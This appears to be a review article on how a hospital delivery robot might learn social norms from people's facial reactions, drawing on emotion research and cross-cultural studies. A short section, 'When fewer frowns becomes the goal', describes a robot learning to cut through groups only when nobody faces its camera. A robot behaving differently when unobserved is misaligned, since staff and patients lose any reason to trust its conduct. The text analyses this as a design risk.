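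This is also a form of credit assignment. The agent doesn't need to know which event caused a particular sanction, because unrelated events will differ from one occasion to the next. Savarimuthu and colleagues also applied the idea to obligations. In a simulated restaurant, a customer was sanctioned for leaving without tipping, so the agent had to notice what was missing from the events before the sanction. A delivery robot might face the same problem if people frowned because it hadn't given a warning.

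Real disapproval is often gentler than a sanction in such a simulation. In *Norm Enforcement with a Soft Touch*, Tzeng, Ajmeri and Singh simulated a pandemic in which agents responded to one another with sanctions, direct messages and hints. Agents that could learn from all three settled on norms faster than simpler agents and received fewer negative sanctions. A frown is closer to a hint than to a fine, so it is encouraging that hints carried useful information. But the simulated agents received hints as data and did not have to recognise them in a face.

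Vinitsky and colleagues let every simulated agent see all the sanctions in its group, including those directed at others. Each agent trained a classifier to predict whether the group would approve or disapprove of an action, and had a built-in motivation to punish what the group punished. Norms emerged, but they benefited the group only under some conditions. A hospital would presumably leave the motivation to punish out of its delivery robot. The classifier would be useful because the robot could learn from frowns at other robots and at people, without offending anybody itself. Candon mentions learning from one person's reaction to another as a future extension of her work. This may be difficult, since the language models that Li and colleagues tested learned little from seeing others sanctioned.

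All three projects are simulations without robots or human participants. They show how an agent can learn norms from sanctions once it knows that a sanction took place. A robot in a hallway would rely on the error-prone detectors described earlier to recognise sanctions.

### What the robot would remember

Systems on physical robots show what a stored rule could look like, though they learned from words. In Tan, Brawer and Scassellati (2018), in *That's Mine! Learning Ownership Relations and Norms for Robots*, a robot called Baxter learned not to throw away other people's belongings. It stored rules such as:

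forbid trash if ownedBy any

Here "any" stands for any person the robot knows of. The delivery robot's rule could have the same form:

forbid passBetween if talking

To learn such a rule, Baxter collects examples of forbidden and allowed actions. It starts with a very general rule and adds conditions until the rule covers the forbidden cases but not the allowed ones. Suppose people standing and talking in the corridor frowned when the delivery robot passed between them, but a nurse told it that it may pass between patients sitting silently in the waiting room. "Never pass between people" is too broad. Adding either "if they are talking" or "if they are standing" fits all the cases. To choose between these conditions, the robot needs a case in which people sit and talk.

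Baxter can also use a rule it already knows to infer facts about a situation. If it knows that it must not throw away things people own, and somebody stops it from throwing away a mug, it concludes that the mug probably has an owner. If the delivery robot is already sure of its rule and gets a frown for passing between two silent people, it may conclude that they had only paused their conversation. People often reason this way, but a robot that always did so could explain away every sign that its rule was wrong.

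The two routes leave the robot with different things in memory:

| | Reaction as a reward | Reaction as a sanction |
|---|---|---|
| What the robot stores | A score for each action in each situation, such as −0.6 for driving through the gap | A rule, "do not pass between people who are talking", with a degree of confidence |
| Effect of another frown | The score drops a little | Confidence in the rule rises |
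| In a different corridor | The score carries over only if the robot treats the situations as similar | The rule applies wherever the robot can tell that people are talking |
| When the robot is late | Enough time saved can outweigh the score | The rule still forbids it, unless it has an exception |
| Checking by hospital staff | They would have to interpret numbers | They can read the rule and correct it |

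The reward approach handles trade-offs better. A robot carrying blood to an operating theatre should perhaps go through the gap, and the urgency of the delivery can outweigh the penalty for doing so without anyone having written an exception.

A single frown should not create a firm rule, so the robot also has to track how uncertain it is. Tan and colleagues attach probabilities to the facts that a rule depends on. If the robot Baxter is 75% sure that a wallet belongs to somebody, the rule against throwing it away applies with a strength of 0.75, and Baxter obeys the rule if that strength is above a threshold its user has set.

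The delivery robot could assign a probability to the rule itself and update it with Bayes' theorem. Suppose it starts with a 20% belief in the rule. If the rule exists, it detects disapproval on only 30% of its drives between talking people, because many people show nothing. If the rule doesn't exist, false alarms still produce an alert on 10% of those drives. Each drive with an alert then triples the odds in favour of the rule, and each drive without one multiplies them by 0.7/0.9, or about 0.78. After three drives with an alert and two without, the belief is about 80%, enough to pass a threshold of 75%. A drive without an alert counts only weakly against the rule, which is right if most people hide their annoyance. Like the taxi's calculation, this one goes wrong if all three alerts came from the same irritable person.

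*What am I allowed to do here?* (Ayub and Wagner, 2020) uses a method by Sarathy and colleagues that gives each norm an interval [α, β], where α is how far the evidence supports the norm and β is how far the evidence leaves it possible. The interval is [0, 1] when nothing is known about the norm, and it narrows as evidence arrives. Unlike a single probability, the interval distinguishes a lack of evidence from conflicting evidence.

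Ayub and Wagner took a Pepper robot to ten places on a university campus, such as kitchens, libraries and bathrooms, and let it ask up to three yes-or-no questions in each about what it was allowed to do. Afterwards, permission to talk loudly was [1, 1] in kitchens and [0, 0] in libraries, while permission to talk quietly in libraries was [0, 0.5], which means that the robot still had some doubt. But a single answer could set a new norm to [0, 0] or [1, 1], making the robot completely certain of it. This may be acceptable when a person has just answered a question, but it would be a mistake with frowns, because the robot could misread one squint at a headlamp as disapproval and stop using a corridor.

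### When fewer frowns becomes the goal

If a robot's reward depends directly on the number of frowns it detects, the robot will do whatever reduces that number. Part of the remedy is to treat frowns as evidence of what people want, as EMPATHIC's taxi did. The taxi had inferred that hitting parked cars was bad, so it would have kept avoiding them even if the observer had left the room.

A robot that is trained only to avoid frowns has an incentive to behave badly when it can't see people's faces. Suppose its reward is R_task − λω, as in the first section, where ω is 1 if the robot detects a frown, and λ is equivalent to 20 seconds of lost time. Going round a group takes five extra seconds. If driving through the gap leads to a detected frown 40% of the time, the penalty is eight seconds on average, so the robot goes round. When everyone has their back to the camera, the chance may fall to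 5% and the average penalty to one second, so the robot drives through. It has learned to go round people only when it is likely enough to detect a frown. This can happen without anyone designing the robot to behave this way, and without the robot understanding what being seen means.

The sanction route is less exposed to this problem, because the rule against passing between talking people doesn't mention faces. But the robot collects its examples only where it can see people's expressions. If "facing the camera" is among the conditions it is allowed to add to a rule, it could learn that driving through a group is forbidden only when the group is looking. Engineers would have to exclude such conditions.

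A robot that counts frowns will also tend to please whoever frowns most. Suppose ten people each meet the robot 20 times, and it drives through their conversation four times and passes by the other 16. One person dislikes robots and frowns every time. The other nine frown only when it interrupts them, one time in five. The first person produces 20 frowns and the rest produce about seven between them, so the robot learns mainly to stay away from people. If it counted how many people had objected to each action, it would find about six against driving through conversations and only one against passing by. That is much better evidence of a shared expectation, but the robot would have to recognise individuals to collect it.

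People may also frown on purpose. Cui and colleagues warn that somebody who knows that a system adapts to reactions may fake them to control it. They give the example of a hospital robot that tries to use busy walkways without causing disruption. A visitor could scowl whenever the robot came near, until it took another route past somebody else's door. Some people have a good reason to do this, such as a cleaner who glares at the robot to keep it off a wet floor, and who is in effect giving explicit feedback. The robot can't tell the visitor from the cleaner by their expressions, but it could ask them why. A rule that included the cleaner's reason, such as "keep off the floor while it is wet", would stop applying once the floor had dried.

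## How can a robot tell a broken norm from mere discomfort?

A robot may detect a frown and trace it to the right action, but that action may only have made someone uncomfortable without breaking a norm. Discomfort is any unpleasant state, and a robot can cause it by being strange, noisy or in the way as well as by being rude. A cleaner who glares to protect a wet floor and a visitor who scowls to keep the robot away from his door look alike on camera. Most frowns are less deliberate but just as ambiguous. Psychologists have studied how people resolve the same ambiguity in one another's faces.

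### Five explanations for a frown

Suppose the delivery robot squeezes past the three people in the corridor, almost brushing a sleeve, and one of them frowns. She may have done so for any of five reasons:

1. The robot broke a norm, because people expect anyone who passes a conversation to leave more room.
2. The robot had a technical failure. Its program planned to leave a metre, but a dirty sensor misjudged the distance.
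3. She dislikes robots, or dislikes anything coming near her, and few other people would mind.
4. The robot is new on the ward, and she is puzzled by it.
5. Her colleague has just told her something worrying, and she hardly noticed the robot.

A robot's error can be both a technical failure and a norm violation, but the remedies differ. Someone should clean the sensor after a technical failure, and the robot should change its route after a norm violation that involves no technical failure. Even the trained coders in the study by Giuliani and colleagues disagreed about which kind of error they were seeing.

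The coffee robot in the university hallway ran into several of these causes. People filmed it in 44% of visits, and Stiber and colleagues take the filming, along with clapping and thumbs up, as a sign of novelty. Of those who came back, 71% stopped filming. Some customers mistook the robot's intended behaviour for errors, and others caused errors without realising it when they tried to help. If the robot learned from the annoyance of customers who had caused an error, it would be correcting itself for their mistake.

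### When discomfort and norms come apart

Sometimes a robot causes discomfort by doing the right thing. A hospital robot might tell visitors that visiting hours are over, and someone who hasn't finished saying goodbye will scowl at it. If the robot treated the scowl as evidence that it had broken a norm, it would gradually stop enforcing visiting hours, starting with the people who resent them most.

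When people interpret an expression, they consider what the other person has at stake. *The Use of Emotions to Infer Norms and Standards* (Hareli, Elkabetz and Hess, 2019) describes an experiment in which participants judged a throw in a made-up ball game from a spectator's expression. They rated the throw as fairly good if a supporter of the thrower looked happy, and also if a supporter of the other side looked blank. A robot could likewise give little weight to a scowl from somebody it has just refused.

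Prejudice is harder to deal with. A bystander might frown whenever the robot stops to help a patient who wears a headscarf, and a robot that learned from those frowns would help her less. If only one person frowns, the robot can attribute it to individual dislike. But if half the waiting room shares the prejudice, their frowns are in a sense evidence of a norm, because a norm is a shared expectation. The robot should still not follow it. Better detection cannot solve this problem, so the hospital has to decide in advance that some rules, such as treating patients equally, hold whatever faces people make.

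Conversely, a robot can break a norm without causing visible discomfort. If it enters a sleeping patient's room at night with its camera running, nobody sees the breach. Other times, people notice a breach but don't dare to react. A patient who depends on the ward staff may not want to seem ungrateful, and a junior nurse may hide her disapproval in front of the consultant who bought the robot. A better camera would not help in either case, because there is no visible reaction to detect.

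### How people infer norms from faces

People can learn an unfamiliar norm from other people's reactions. Hareli, Moran-Amir and colleagues (2013), in *Emotions as signals of normative conduct*, showed participants three photographs of an invented tea ceremony. In the first two, members of a group drank their tea in the same way while the others watched with neutral faces. In the third, another member drank it differently, and the others looked angry, sad or neutral. Participants then said what somebody who wanted to act in the spirit of the group would do.

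In their 2019 chapter, Hareli and colleagues report that 26 of 41 participants (63%) named the right way to drink after seeing angry faces, compared with 11 of 38 (29%) after sad faces and 10 of 39 (26%) after neutral faces. Participants could in principle have worked out the norm by noticing that two people did one thing and one did another, but about three quarters of those who saw sad or neutral faces didn't.

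The usual explanation of this result comes from appraisal theory, which holds that an emotion depends on how a person evaluates an event. Sadness, fear and anger all involve the judgement that an event is unpleasant or blocks a goal. Anger also involves the judgement that the event breaks a norm. An observer who sees anger can infer that judgement, even without knowing what happened.

de Melo, Carnevale and colleagues, in *Reading People's Minds from Emotion Expressions in Interdependent Decision Making*, call this reverse appraisal and describe it as turning a function round:

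appraisal: (event, state of mind) → emotion

reverse appraisal: (event, emotion) → state of mind

People use both the face and the event to interpret a reaction. A program that uses only the face, as the reaction mapping in EMPATHIC did, lacks information about the event.

In one experiment, 40 people played 25 rounds of the prisoner's dilemma against a computer character. Each player gains by betraying the other, but both do worse if both betray than if both cooperate. In both versions of the experiment, the character betrayed first and then copied the participant's last move. For half the participants, it smiled when both sides had cooperated and looked regretful when it had exploited them. For the other half, it did the reverse. Participants cooperated in 45% of rounds with the first version and 24% with the second, so the effect of the smile depended on what it followed. In another experiment,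 written statements such as "I like this outcome" worked as well as the smile, which suggests that people respond more to the judgement behind an expression than to the expression itself.

### Which emotions point to a norm

Anger is a clearer sign of a norm violation than sadness or a neutral face. Hareli, Kafetsios and Hess (2015), in *A cross-cultural study on emotion expression and the learning of social norms*, repeated the tea ceremony with 1,135 people in four countries. On a scale from 0 to 6, participants rated the likelihood of a violation at 3.8 on average after angry faces, 3.2 after sad faces and 2.2 after neutral ones. Participants who saw more anger in the faces were more likely to suspect a violation and to state the norm correctly. Those who saw more sadness were also more likely to suspect a violation, but were no better at stating the norm.

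Anger mattered most when the norm was easy to overlook. The group drank with both hands in some versions, which is unusual in all four countries, and with one hand in others. Participants learned the two-handed norm more often than the one-handed norm (40% against 21%). This difference appeared after sad and neutral faces but was not statistically significant after angry ones. Much of what a ward robot needs to learn is also unremarkable, such as which side of the corridor people keep to.

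Disgust is at least as clear a sign of a broken norm as anger. In the last of the three studies that *Emotions as guardians of group norms* (Heerdink, Koning and colleagues, 2019) reports in full, 399 people read about two strangers, Ben and Tom, who were talking outside a company about something Ben had done that morning. The story didn't say what he had done. On a scale from 1 to 5, participants rated the inappropriateness of Ben's behaviour as 2.3 if the story mentioned no emotion, 3.3 if Tom was angry and 3.4 if Tom was disgusted. Inferring a broken norm from anger helps a newcomer who has nothing else to go on, but a robot should be wary of doing the same, because Tom may be angry with everybody.

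Heerdink and colleagues also found that the two emotions suggest different kinds of norm. Anger points relatively more to unfairness or harm, and disgust to contamination. A robot might use this distinction to tell whether people object to it cutting through a conversation or to it carrying soiled linen past the lunch trolley. However, the difference was small, and a detector that has trouble finding a frown is unlikely to be able to use it. In the story of Ben and Tom, ratings for contamination were 3.1 after anger and 3.4 after disgust, while ratings for unfairness and harm were about 3.2 after both.

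These experiments presented the emotion directly, in a posed expression or a written description. A robot in a corridor that sees a lowered brow must first work out whether the person is angry, because people also lower their brows when they are concentrating or confused.

### How well people do with real faces

With genuine expressions and no other information, people do much worse. *Reasoning about the antecedents of emotions* (Houlihan, Ong and colleagues, 2022) used a British television game played for real money. Two players secretly choose to split a jackpot or steal it. If both split, they share it. If only one steals, that player gets everything, and if both steal, neither gets anything. The study used 88 silent five-second clips, each showing one player learning the result, and 93 people guessed from each clip what both players had chosen.

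The viewers knew the rules and had only four answers to choose from, yet they were right for 36.6% of the clips, compared with 25% for guessing. No viewer was right for more than 53%. When both players had tried to steal, viewers were right for only 15.9% of clips, and mostly thought the players had shared the money. The surer they were about those clips, the more often they were wrong.

Houlihan and colleagues reproduced these mistakes with a model that goes from the face to an emotion and from the emotion to an event:

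P(event | face) = Σ P(event | emotion) × P(emotion | face)

The sum runs over the emotions the player might be feeling. One group of people judged the players' emotions from the clips. Another group read what had happened in each game and predicted how the players would feel. The model combined the two sets of judgements without any tuning. It was right for 33.9% of the clips, close to the viewers' figure, and made much the same errors. Houlihan and colleagues conclude that people compare what they see with what they expect somebody in each situation to feel, rather than simply recognising an emotion in a face, and that they make the same mistake repeatedly if those expectations are wrong.

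The delivery robot has one advantage over the television viewers, who had to guess the event. It can detect that it has just passed close to three people, so it has to decide only whether this caused the frown. To do that, it needs expectations about how people feel when a robot brushes past them, and if its engineers base these on their own intuitions, it will repeat their mistakes.

### Is a lively robot's mistake ruder?

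What people feel may also depend on how the robot otherwise behaves. Topoglu, Krueger and colleagues (2026), in *Multilevel dynamics of the brain, hormones, mind, and behavior*, studied a robot whose errors broke the norms of cooperative conversation. According to Drexel University's *An Expressive Robot Has More to Lose When It Makes Mistakes*, 50 men each spent about two and a half hours with Pepper, a humanoid robot controlled by a hidden operator. For half of them, Pepper nodded, gestured and made eye contact. For the others, it said the same things without moving. After two faultless sessions, it began to interrupt, make irrelevant remarks and defend its advice with bad arguments.

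The men lost trust in both versions of the robot, but sensors on the forehead recorded increased activity in two regions at the front of the brain only for the expressive version's errors. One region responds to uncertainty and broken expectations, and the other helps people work out what somebody intends. Among men who met the expressive robot, those with more oxytocin in their saliva during the errors trusted it less, although this hormone is better known for its role in bonding. In *When Expressive Humanoid Robots Are Awkward, People Become Wary, Study Says*, an article in the trade magazine IMPO, the researchers claim that expressive cues appear to turn a mistake from a technical malfunction into a social violation.

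The claim is plausible, but the evidence is indirect. The researchers inferred how the men classified the errors from which parts of their brains were active, and the same activity could mean that nonsense from a lively robot is harder to follow. In the main experiment the errors always came last, and a check that varied the order gave only slight support. The participants were all young men, and the chain linking brain activity, oxytocin and trust comes from exploratory analyses. The surveys covered trust and rapport, but asking the men whether Pepper had seemed rude or broken would have tested the claim more directly.

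If the claim holds, the same frown means different things depending on the robot. People who frown at a nodding humanoid that cuts through a conversation are more likely to be objecting to its manners, while people who frown at a trolley on wheels are more likely to suspect a fault.

### The close pass in numbers

The delivery robot can use Bayes' theorem to weigh the five explanations for the frown, as EMPATHIC's taxi did with its rankings. Suppose exactly one of the five applies to each close pass. The table's starting probabilities and chances of a frown are invented. If one person's dislike is the cause, she frowns 40% of the time and the other two people frown 20% of the time, the same rate as if nothing about the robot bothered them.

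| Cause | Probability before any frown | Chance of a frown | Probability after one frown | Probability after three independent frowns |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Norm violation | 10% | 50% | 18% | 54% |
| Technical failure | 10% | 30% | 11% | 12% |
| One person's dislike | 20% | 40% (others 20%) | 29% | 14% |
| Novelty | 20% | 20% | 14% | 7% |
| Something unrelated | 40% | 20% | 29% | 14% |

After one frown, the calculation for a norm violation is:

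P(violation | frown) = 0.1 × 0.5 / (0.05 + 0.03 + 0.08 + 0.04 + 0.08) = 0.05 / 0.28 ≈ 18%

A frown is more likely after a norm violation than after any other cause on the list. But after one frown, a violation is less likely than personal dislike or an unrelated cause, because those were more common to begin with. If three people frown, the robot multiplies by the chance of a frown once for each person. The violation then has a weight of 0.1 × 0.5³ = 0.0125 out of a total of 0.0232, a probability of 54%.

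That 54% depends on the three people reacting independently, which people in a group rarely do. The coffee robot's customers, for example, triggered reactions in one another. de Melo and colleagues describe two ways emotions spread. In emotional contagion, people automatically imitate the faces around them and come to feel something similar. In social appraisal, other people's emotions change how a person judges the event. In a study they cite, students reacted more angrily to a poor grade when other students were angry about it, and more sadly when the others were sad.

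If the second and third person simply copy the first, their frowns add no information, and the probability of a violation stays at 18%. If instead each of them copies the first frown half the time and otherwise reacts independently, the chance that each frowns is 75% after a violation, 65% after a technical failure and 60% otherwise. These figures are much closer together, so the robot learns less from the extra frowns, and the probability of a violation rises to about 25%.

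Disapproval from three people who meet the robot at different times is much better evidence of a broken norm than disapproval from three people in conversation. The group in conversation is close to the worst case, because they are looking at one another's faces and may be reacting to each other.

### What silence is worth

The absence of a frown is also evidence. If the robot sees one person frown while the other two clearly don't react, the probability of a violation is about 8%, slightly lower than before anyone reacted. This is because, with these figures, a real violation would probably have made at least one other person frown.

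People draw the same conclusion. In their four-country study, Hareli and colleagues found that the more indifferent the onlookers at the tea ceremony seemed, the less likely participants were to think anybody had broken a norm. Participants apparently took the group's indifference to mean that nothing noteworthy had happened. That is sensible at a tea ceremony, where all the onlookers are watching the drinker, know the custom and belong to the group. In a corridor, people may seem indifferent because they have their backs turned, are visiting for the first time or are afraid to offend.

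Silence is stronger evidence that the robot broke no norm when people are more likely to react to violations. Suppose the robot starts with a 10% probability that its way of passing people violates a norm. People frown at 20% of harmless passes, and ten different people don't frown. If people frown at half of all violations, the probability falls to about 0.1%. On a ward where patients are so reluctant to show annoyance that they frown at only 25% of violations, it falls only to between 5% and 6%. The robot sees the same footage in both cases, so before treating silence as permission, it needs to know how freely people on that ward show annoyance, and it can't learn this from the silence.

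A robot may also see less disapproval because the people who mind it most have started taking the stairs, leaving the corridor to those who don't care. If it learns to pass a little closer each time nobody objects, it will drive away more of the people who would have frowned, and see even less disapproval.

### Checking, comparing, repeating and asking

Researchers have used or proposed four ways of narrowing down the cause, and each works against some explanations and not others.

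| Explanation | Checking what the robot was doing | Comparing several people | Watching repeated passes | Asking |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Technical failure | Good, if the robot logged the fault | No help | Helps if the fault is occasional | Weak, since people can't see the cause |
| One person's dislike | No help | Good | Good, if the people change | Good |
| Novelty | No help | Weak, since the robot is new to most people | Good, but disapproval may fade too | Fair |
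| Something unrelated | Helps if the robot was idle | Good, unless the group shares the cause | Good | Good |
| A rule rightly enforced | Good, since the robot knows it was enforcing the rule | No help | No help | Weak, since the person may still object |
| Shared prejudice | Helps only if the hospital has forbidden the behaviour | No help | No help | Weak, since people may hide their reasons |
| A breach nobody reacted to | Helps only if the robot already knows the norm | No help | No help | Good, if people feel free to answer |

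Checking what the robot was doing requires no effort from people. The 2025 system by Stiber and colleagues does this before asking the user whether things are going to plan. If more than half of the last four seconds of video looks like a reaction to an error, the system checks whether the robot is moving or has moved within the past three seconds. If not, it ignores the reaction.

This works for an arm on a table that spends much of its time still. A delivery robot is nearly always moving, so it would ignore almost nothing, and a three-second limit would also discard slow reactions. The robot would learn more by comparing its planned distance with the actual distance. If this rules out a technical failure, the probability of a violation after one frown is 20% instead of 18%, and after three independent frowns it is 61% instead of 54%. The gain is small because technical failure was never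 the main alternative explanation.

A robot can separate a norm from one person's dislike by comparing several people's reactions, provided it chooses those people carefully. Hareli and colleagues point out that a reaction teaches a norm only if the person reacting knows the norm. A nurse's frown is better evidence of a ward's customs than a first-time visitor's, although the visitor may know just as well not to barge through a conversation. They also suggest that people may give more weight to the reactions of senior members of a group, but say that this still needs research. A robot that gave a consultant's frowns extra weight might mistake the consultant's preferences for norms.

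People also consider what sort of person is reacting. *A Bayesian Model of Mind Reading from Decisions and Emotions* proposes a mathematical model of how players in the prisoner's dilemma use an opponent's choices and expressions to infer how much that person cares about others. A robot could similarly learn that one visitor frowns at everything, but it would have to keep a record of how each person reacts.

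Repeated events separate the causes better than a single event can. With the invented figures, 20 close passes, each past a different person, would produce about ten frowns if the robot were violating a norm and about four if the cause were novelty or something unrelated. The robot should also count frowns at wide passes in the same corridor, because bad lighting or bad news will affect both kinds of pass equally. The tea ceremony included such a contrast, since participants saw two neutral reactions before the angry one.

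Novelty fades with repetition, as it did for the people who stopped filming the coffee robot, so frowns that persist for months probably have another cause. Frowns that stop are harder to interpret, because people may have got used to the robot or given up on it. The players whom Yasuda's robot insulted reacted less the second time. Relying on repetition also means that the robot keeps squeezing past people until it has seen enough frowns to be sure that it shouldn't.

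The strongest remedy is for the robot to ask. With the figures above, one frown roughly doubles the odds that the robot broke a norm. If a nurse correctly answers whether it did nine times out of ten, her "yes, that was wrong" multiplies the odds by nine, about as much as three independent frowns.

The wording of a robot's question affects whether it learns about a norm or about one person's discomfort. The 2025 system never mentions errors in its questions, to avoid making the robot seem unreliable, and if the user says that all is well, it becomes less sensitive for a while. One of the planned errors was a seven-second pause between two boxes. The researchers expected that some participants would not see it as an error, and included it to test whether the system would follow each person's own view. Following individual views is right for serving one user, but a norm has to be shared. If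 the robot asks "Did I bother you?", an honest "yes" reveals discomfort, which fits most of the five explanations. It could learn about the norm by asking "Should a robot pass between people who are talking?", which even someone who was not personally bothered can answer.

The robot also can't rely on how people phrase their complaints. In another of their studies, Heerdink and colleagues had 174 people read about a woman who watched a friend greedily eat their shared snacks and exclaimed either "You cannot do this!" or "I think you cannot do this!". The first appeals to a general standard and the second to a personal one, but the wording made no clear difference to the norms readers inferred.

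The delivery robot could save up its doubtful cases and ask several staff members about them separately at the end of a shift, rather than asking the people it has just interrupted. Asking them separately also keeps them from copying one another's answers. But this leaves out patients and visitors, some of whom were afraid to frown and may also be afraid to complain to the ward's own robot. They might be more candid on an anonymous form or with someone who doesn't work on the ward.

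## Do disapproving expressions mean the same thing across cultures and individuals?

Some of the people the delivery robot meets grew up in other countries, and some have faces that hardly move. The robot could learn from all of them in the same way if a scowl meant the same thing on every face, but psychologists have argued for decades about whether it does. People around the world seem to use their faces somewhat alike on average, but a single expression is weak evidence of a feeling anywhere. Expressions of anger and disgust, the emotions that most clearly signal a broken norm, also seem to be harder to recognize across cultures than expressions of happiness.

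### Photographs and word lists

The psychologist Paul Ekman argued that people everywhere express six basic emotions (anger, disgust, fear, happiness, sadness and surprise) with the same facial movements. Much of the evidence comes from experiments in which people match photographs of posed faces to words on a list. Westerners choose the expected word about 85% of the time, according to Lisa Feldman Barrett's website, and people in eastern cultures do so less often. Barrett, a psychologist at Northeastern University and a leading critic of Ekman's view, argues that the agreement disappears when researchers change the task slightly.

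Ekman's best evidence against the idea that people learn these faces from films came from his work with the Fore, a remote people in Papua New Guinea. *Emotional Expressions Reconsidered* (Barrett, Adolphs and colleagues, 2019) describes one of his tests. He read the Fore short stories and asked them to show the face they would make in each situation. He then played videotapes of nine of them to 34 American students, who chose which of six emotions each face showed. The students recognised happiness 73% of the time, sadness 68%, anger 51% and disgust 46%. For surprise and fear they did no better than guessing.

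Supporters of universality have often treated any recognition score above chance as a success. Emotion Researcher's *Understanding the Face as a Dynamic Communication Tool* objects that this hides large differences, since 85% and 51% both count as successes when guessing would give 17%. A robot that recognised half of the angry faces it saw would be much less useful than one that recognised 85%.

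Other remote communities gave different answers. Penn State's *Chapter 9*, a textbook chapter on anger, describes a study in which 91% of Spaniards chose the scowl as the angry face, but only 7% of Trobriand Islanders, who also live in Papua New Guinea, did. The islanders' most common choice, at 30%, was the wide-eyed gasp that Ekman classed as fear. A robot that relied on scowls to detect anger would therefore work poorly on a Trobriand ward.

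### The face people expect

Jack, Garrod and colleagues (2012), in *Facial expressions of emotion are not culturally universal*, used short computer animations of randomly combined facial movements instead of posed photographs. Fifteen Western and 15 East Asian observers each sorted 4,800 animations into the six emotions or "don't know". The researchers then worked out which movements went with which answers to reconstruct the face that each observer associated with each emotion.

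Western observers associated each emotion with a distinct set of muscle movements, while the East Asian observers' sets for different emotions overlapped. Everyone agreed about smiles, HuffPost UK reported, but the East Asian answers formed no clear categories for surprise, fear, disgust and anger. Western observers relied more on the mouth and East Asian observers more on the eyes, according to the review *Representations of facial expressions since Darwin*. This difference matters in hospitals, where surgical masks hide the mouth.

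A critic in Discover's *Do people from different cultures express emotions differently?* found the differences surprising but the claims overblown. The method also shows what people expect a face to look like, which may differ from the expressions people actually make. The six categories come from modern American English, as Barrett and colleagues point out, so some of the overlap may mean only that East Asian observers divide up emotions differently.

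In *Cultural facial expressions dynamically convey emotion category and intensity information*, Chen, Messinger and colleagues (2024) used a similar method with 60 Western Europeans and 60 East Asians, who also rated how intense each emotion looked. They trained classifiers on one culture's expected faces and tested them on the other's. Happiness, surprise and sadness carried over, but anger didn't, although the classifiers could still classify its intensity. Disgust and fear also did worse across cultures. East Asian observers recognised anger by a raised upper lip, so a detector built around lowered brows might detect a strong reaction in a person from East Asia without classifying it as anger.

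### Six million videos

Cowen and Keltner (2020), in *Sixteen facial expressions occur in similar contexts worldwide*, studied facial expressions in everyday videos. English speakers in India labelled 186,744 short clips with words such as "anger", "doubt" and "pain", and a neural network learned to label faces the same way. The researchers ran it on six million public videos from 144 countries and used other programs to identify the setting, such as a wedding or a fireworks display.

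In each of 12 world regions, the researchers measured how strongly each of 16 expressions went with each setting. Amusement, for example, went with practical jokes, and triumph with sport. The associations were 70% preserved across regions. For half of the videos, a program identified the setting from the title and description alone, so the faces could not influence it. The pattern in those videos was similar but slightly weaker.

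Barrett's main objection, in Scientific American's *A Smile at a Wedding and a Cheer at a Soccer Game*, is that all the raters came from one culture (they were English speakers in India) and had to choose emotion words instead of descriptions such as "scowl". The emotion words matter little to the main result, because the same faces would still have turned up in the same settings if the categories had been called "type 1" to "type 16". But the raters' categories did decide which faces the network grouped together, so it would not have captured any difference that the raters didn't notice. The results also provide little evidence about feelings, and Cowen agrees that nobody can tell what a person feels from their facial movements.

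The 70% figure measures how similar the regions' tables of associations were, not the share of people who make the same expression at a wedding. An association can be the same in every region and still be too weak for a robot to infer much about one bystander.

### How often angry people scowl

Barrett and colleagues' review focuses on that weakness. It reports an analysis of 47 studies with 3,599 people, in which the expected face appeared in 19% of emotional events on average, ranging from 15% to 25% depending on the emotion. Barrett told the Association for Psychological Science that people scowl about a quarter of the time when they are angry, and also scowl when concentrating.

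Most of the studies did not report how often the expected face appeared without the emotion, which the robot also needs to know. If people scowl 25% of the time when angry and 5% of the time when calm, a scowl multiplies the odds of anger by five. But if calm people on a busy ward also scowl 25% of the time because they are reading charts, a scowl there is no evidence of anger.

*Professional actors demonstrate variability, not stereotypical expressions* analysed photographs of actors responding to detailed scenarios. It found moderately reliable expressions for fear, happiness and surprise, but not for anger or the other nine emotions it covered.

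According to Scientific American, Ekman's supporters accept that expressions vary considerably but argue that six textbook faces are a poor test of what a face can convey, particularly together with the voice, the body and the situation. Some newer evidence supports them. *How emotion is experienced and expressed in multiple cultures* examined 45,231 facial reactions to 2,185 emotional videos, mostly in North America, Europe and Japan. Facial movements predicted at least 12 dimensions of what people said they felt, despite "massive individual differences". Many movements differed in intensity in Japan but accompanied similar feelings.

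This helps a robot only if it can measure subtle movements and knows what the person is reacting to, as the researchers did with their videos.

### Showing disapproval

The dispute mixes several questions. *Faking It Isn't Making It* (Dawel, Krumhuber and Palermo, 2025) separates how people produce expressions, how accurately others infer feelings from them, and how others respond to a face whatever the person feels. Most research uses posed faces, which suit only the last question. The acts people disapprove of also vary, which matters for a robot that learns norms.

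Norms about how to object to a norm violation vary between societies. Eriksson, Strimling and colleagues (2021), in *Perceptions of the appropriate response to norm violation in 57 societies*, asked 22,863 people to rate four responses to behaviour such as listening to music on headphones at a funeral: making an angry remark, gossiping about the person, avoiding the person in future, or doing nothing. People rated doing nothing as the most appropriate response in 31 countries and the angry remark in the other 26. In 17 of the 31, gossip was the preferred way of showing disapproval, and in Thailand it was avoidance.

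A robot would detect an angry remark and perhaps notice avoidance, but it would probably miss gossip. Gossip was more acceptable in richer countries, which are also likely to buy the first hospital robots. Staff there might complain to one another about a robot without it detecting their disapproval.

Eriksson and colleagues found that almost everywhere, the worse people thought an act was, the more appropriate they found it to confront, avoid or gossip about the person responsible. So a robot could compare its own actions within one hospital, and the action that drew more disapproval would probably be the worse one, but it could not compare a hospital in Bangkok with one in Berlin this way. The study measured opinions about human offenders, though, and people may feel freer to scold a machine.

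The same movement can also mean different things in different cultures. Barrett and colleagues report that the eyebrow flash, a quick raising of the brows, signals "yes" among Samoans, is a greeting between friends in Europe and the United States, and is an impolite greeting between adults in Japan. In the conversations Liu and colleagues studied, some people raised their eyebrows after a robot had failed repeatedly. A detector trained on such recordings to associate raised brows with errors could misclassify a Samoan person's "yes" as a reaction to an error.

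### Reading disapproval

People also differ in what they conclude from someone else's disapproval. When Hareli and colleagues showed their invented tea ceremony in four countries, participants in Germany, Israel and the United States thought a violation more likely if the onlookers looked angry than if they looked sad. Greek participants thought a violation about equally likely in both cases. Greek and German coders labelling the same videos for the robot might therefore disagree about which sad-looking onlookers had seen a norm violation.

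*Data-driven psychophysical methods to diversify SIAs and address bias* (2026), a review of how to design the faces of artificial agents, reports that people in East Asian cultures often recognise the standard facial expressions of anger and disgust much less accurately than Westerners do. It also says that a broad smile, which Westerners associate with competence, can suggest naivety or incompetence in eastern cultures. A robot that smiled broadly while apologising might therefore earn more disapproval in some places than in others.

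### Disapproving of different acts

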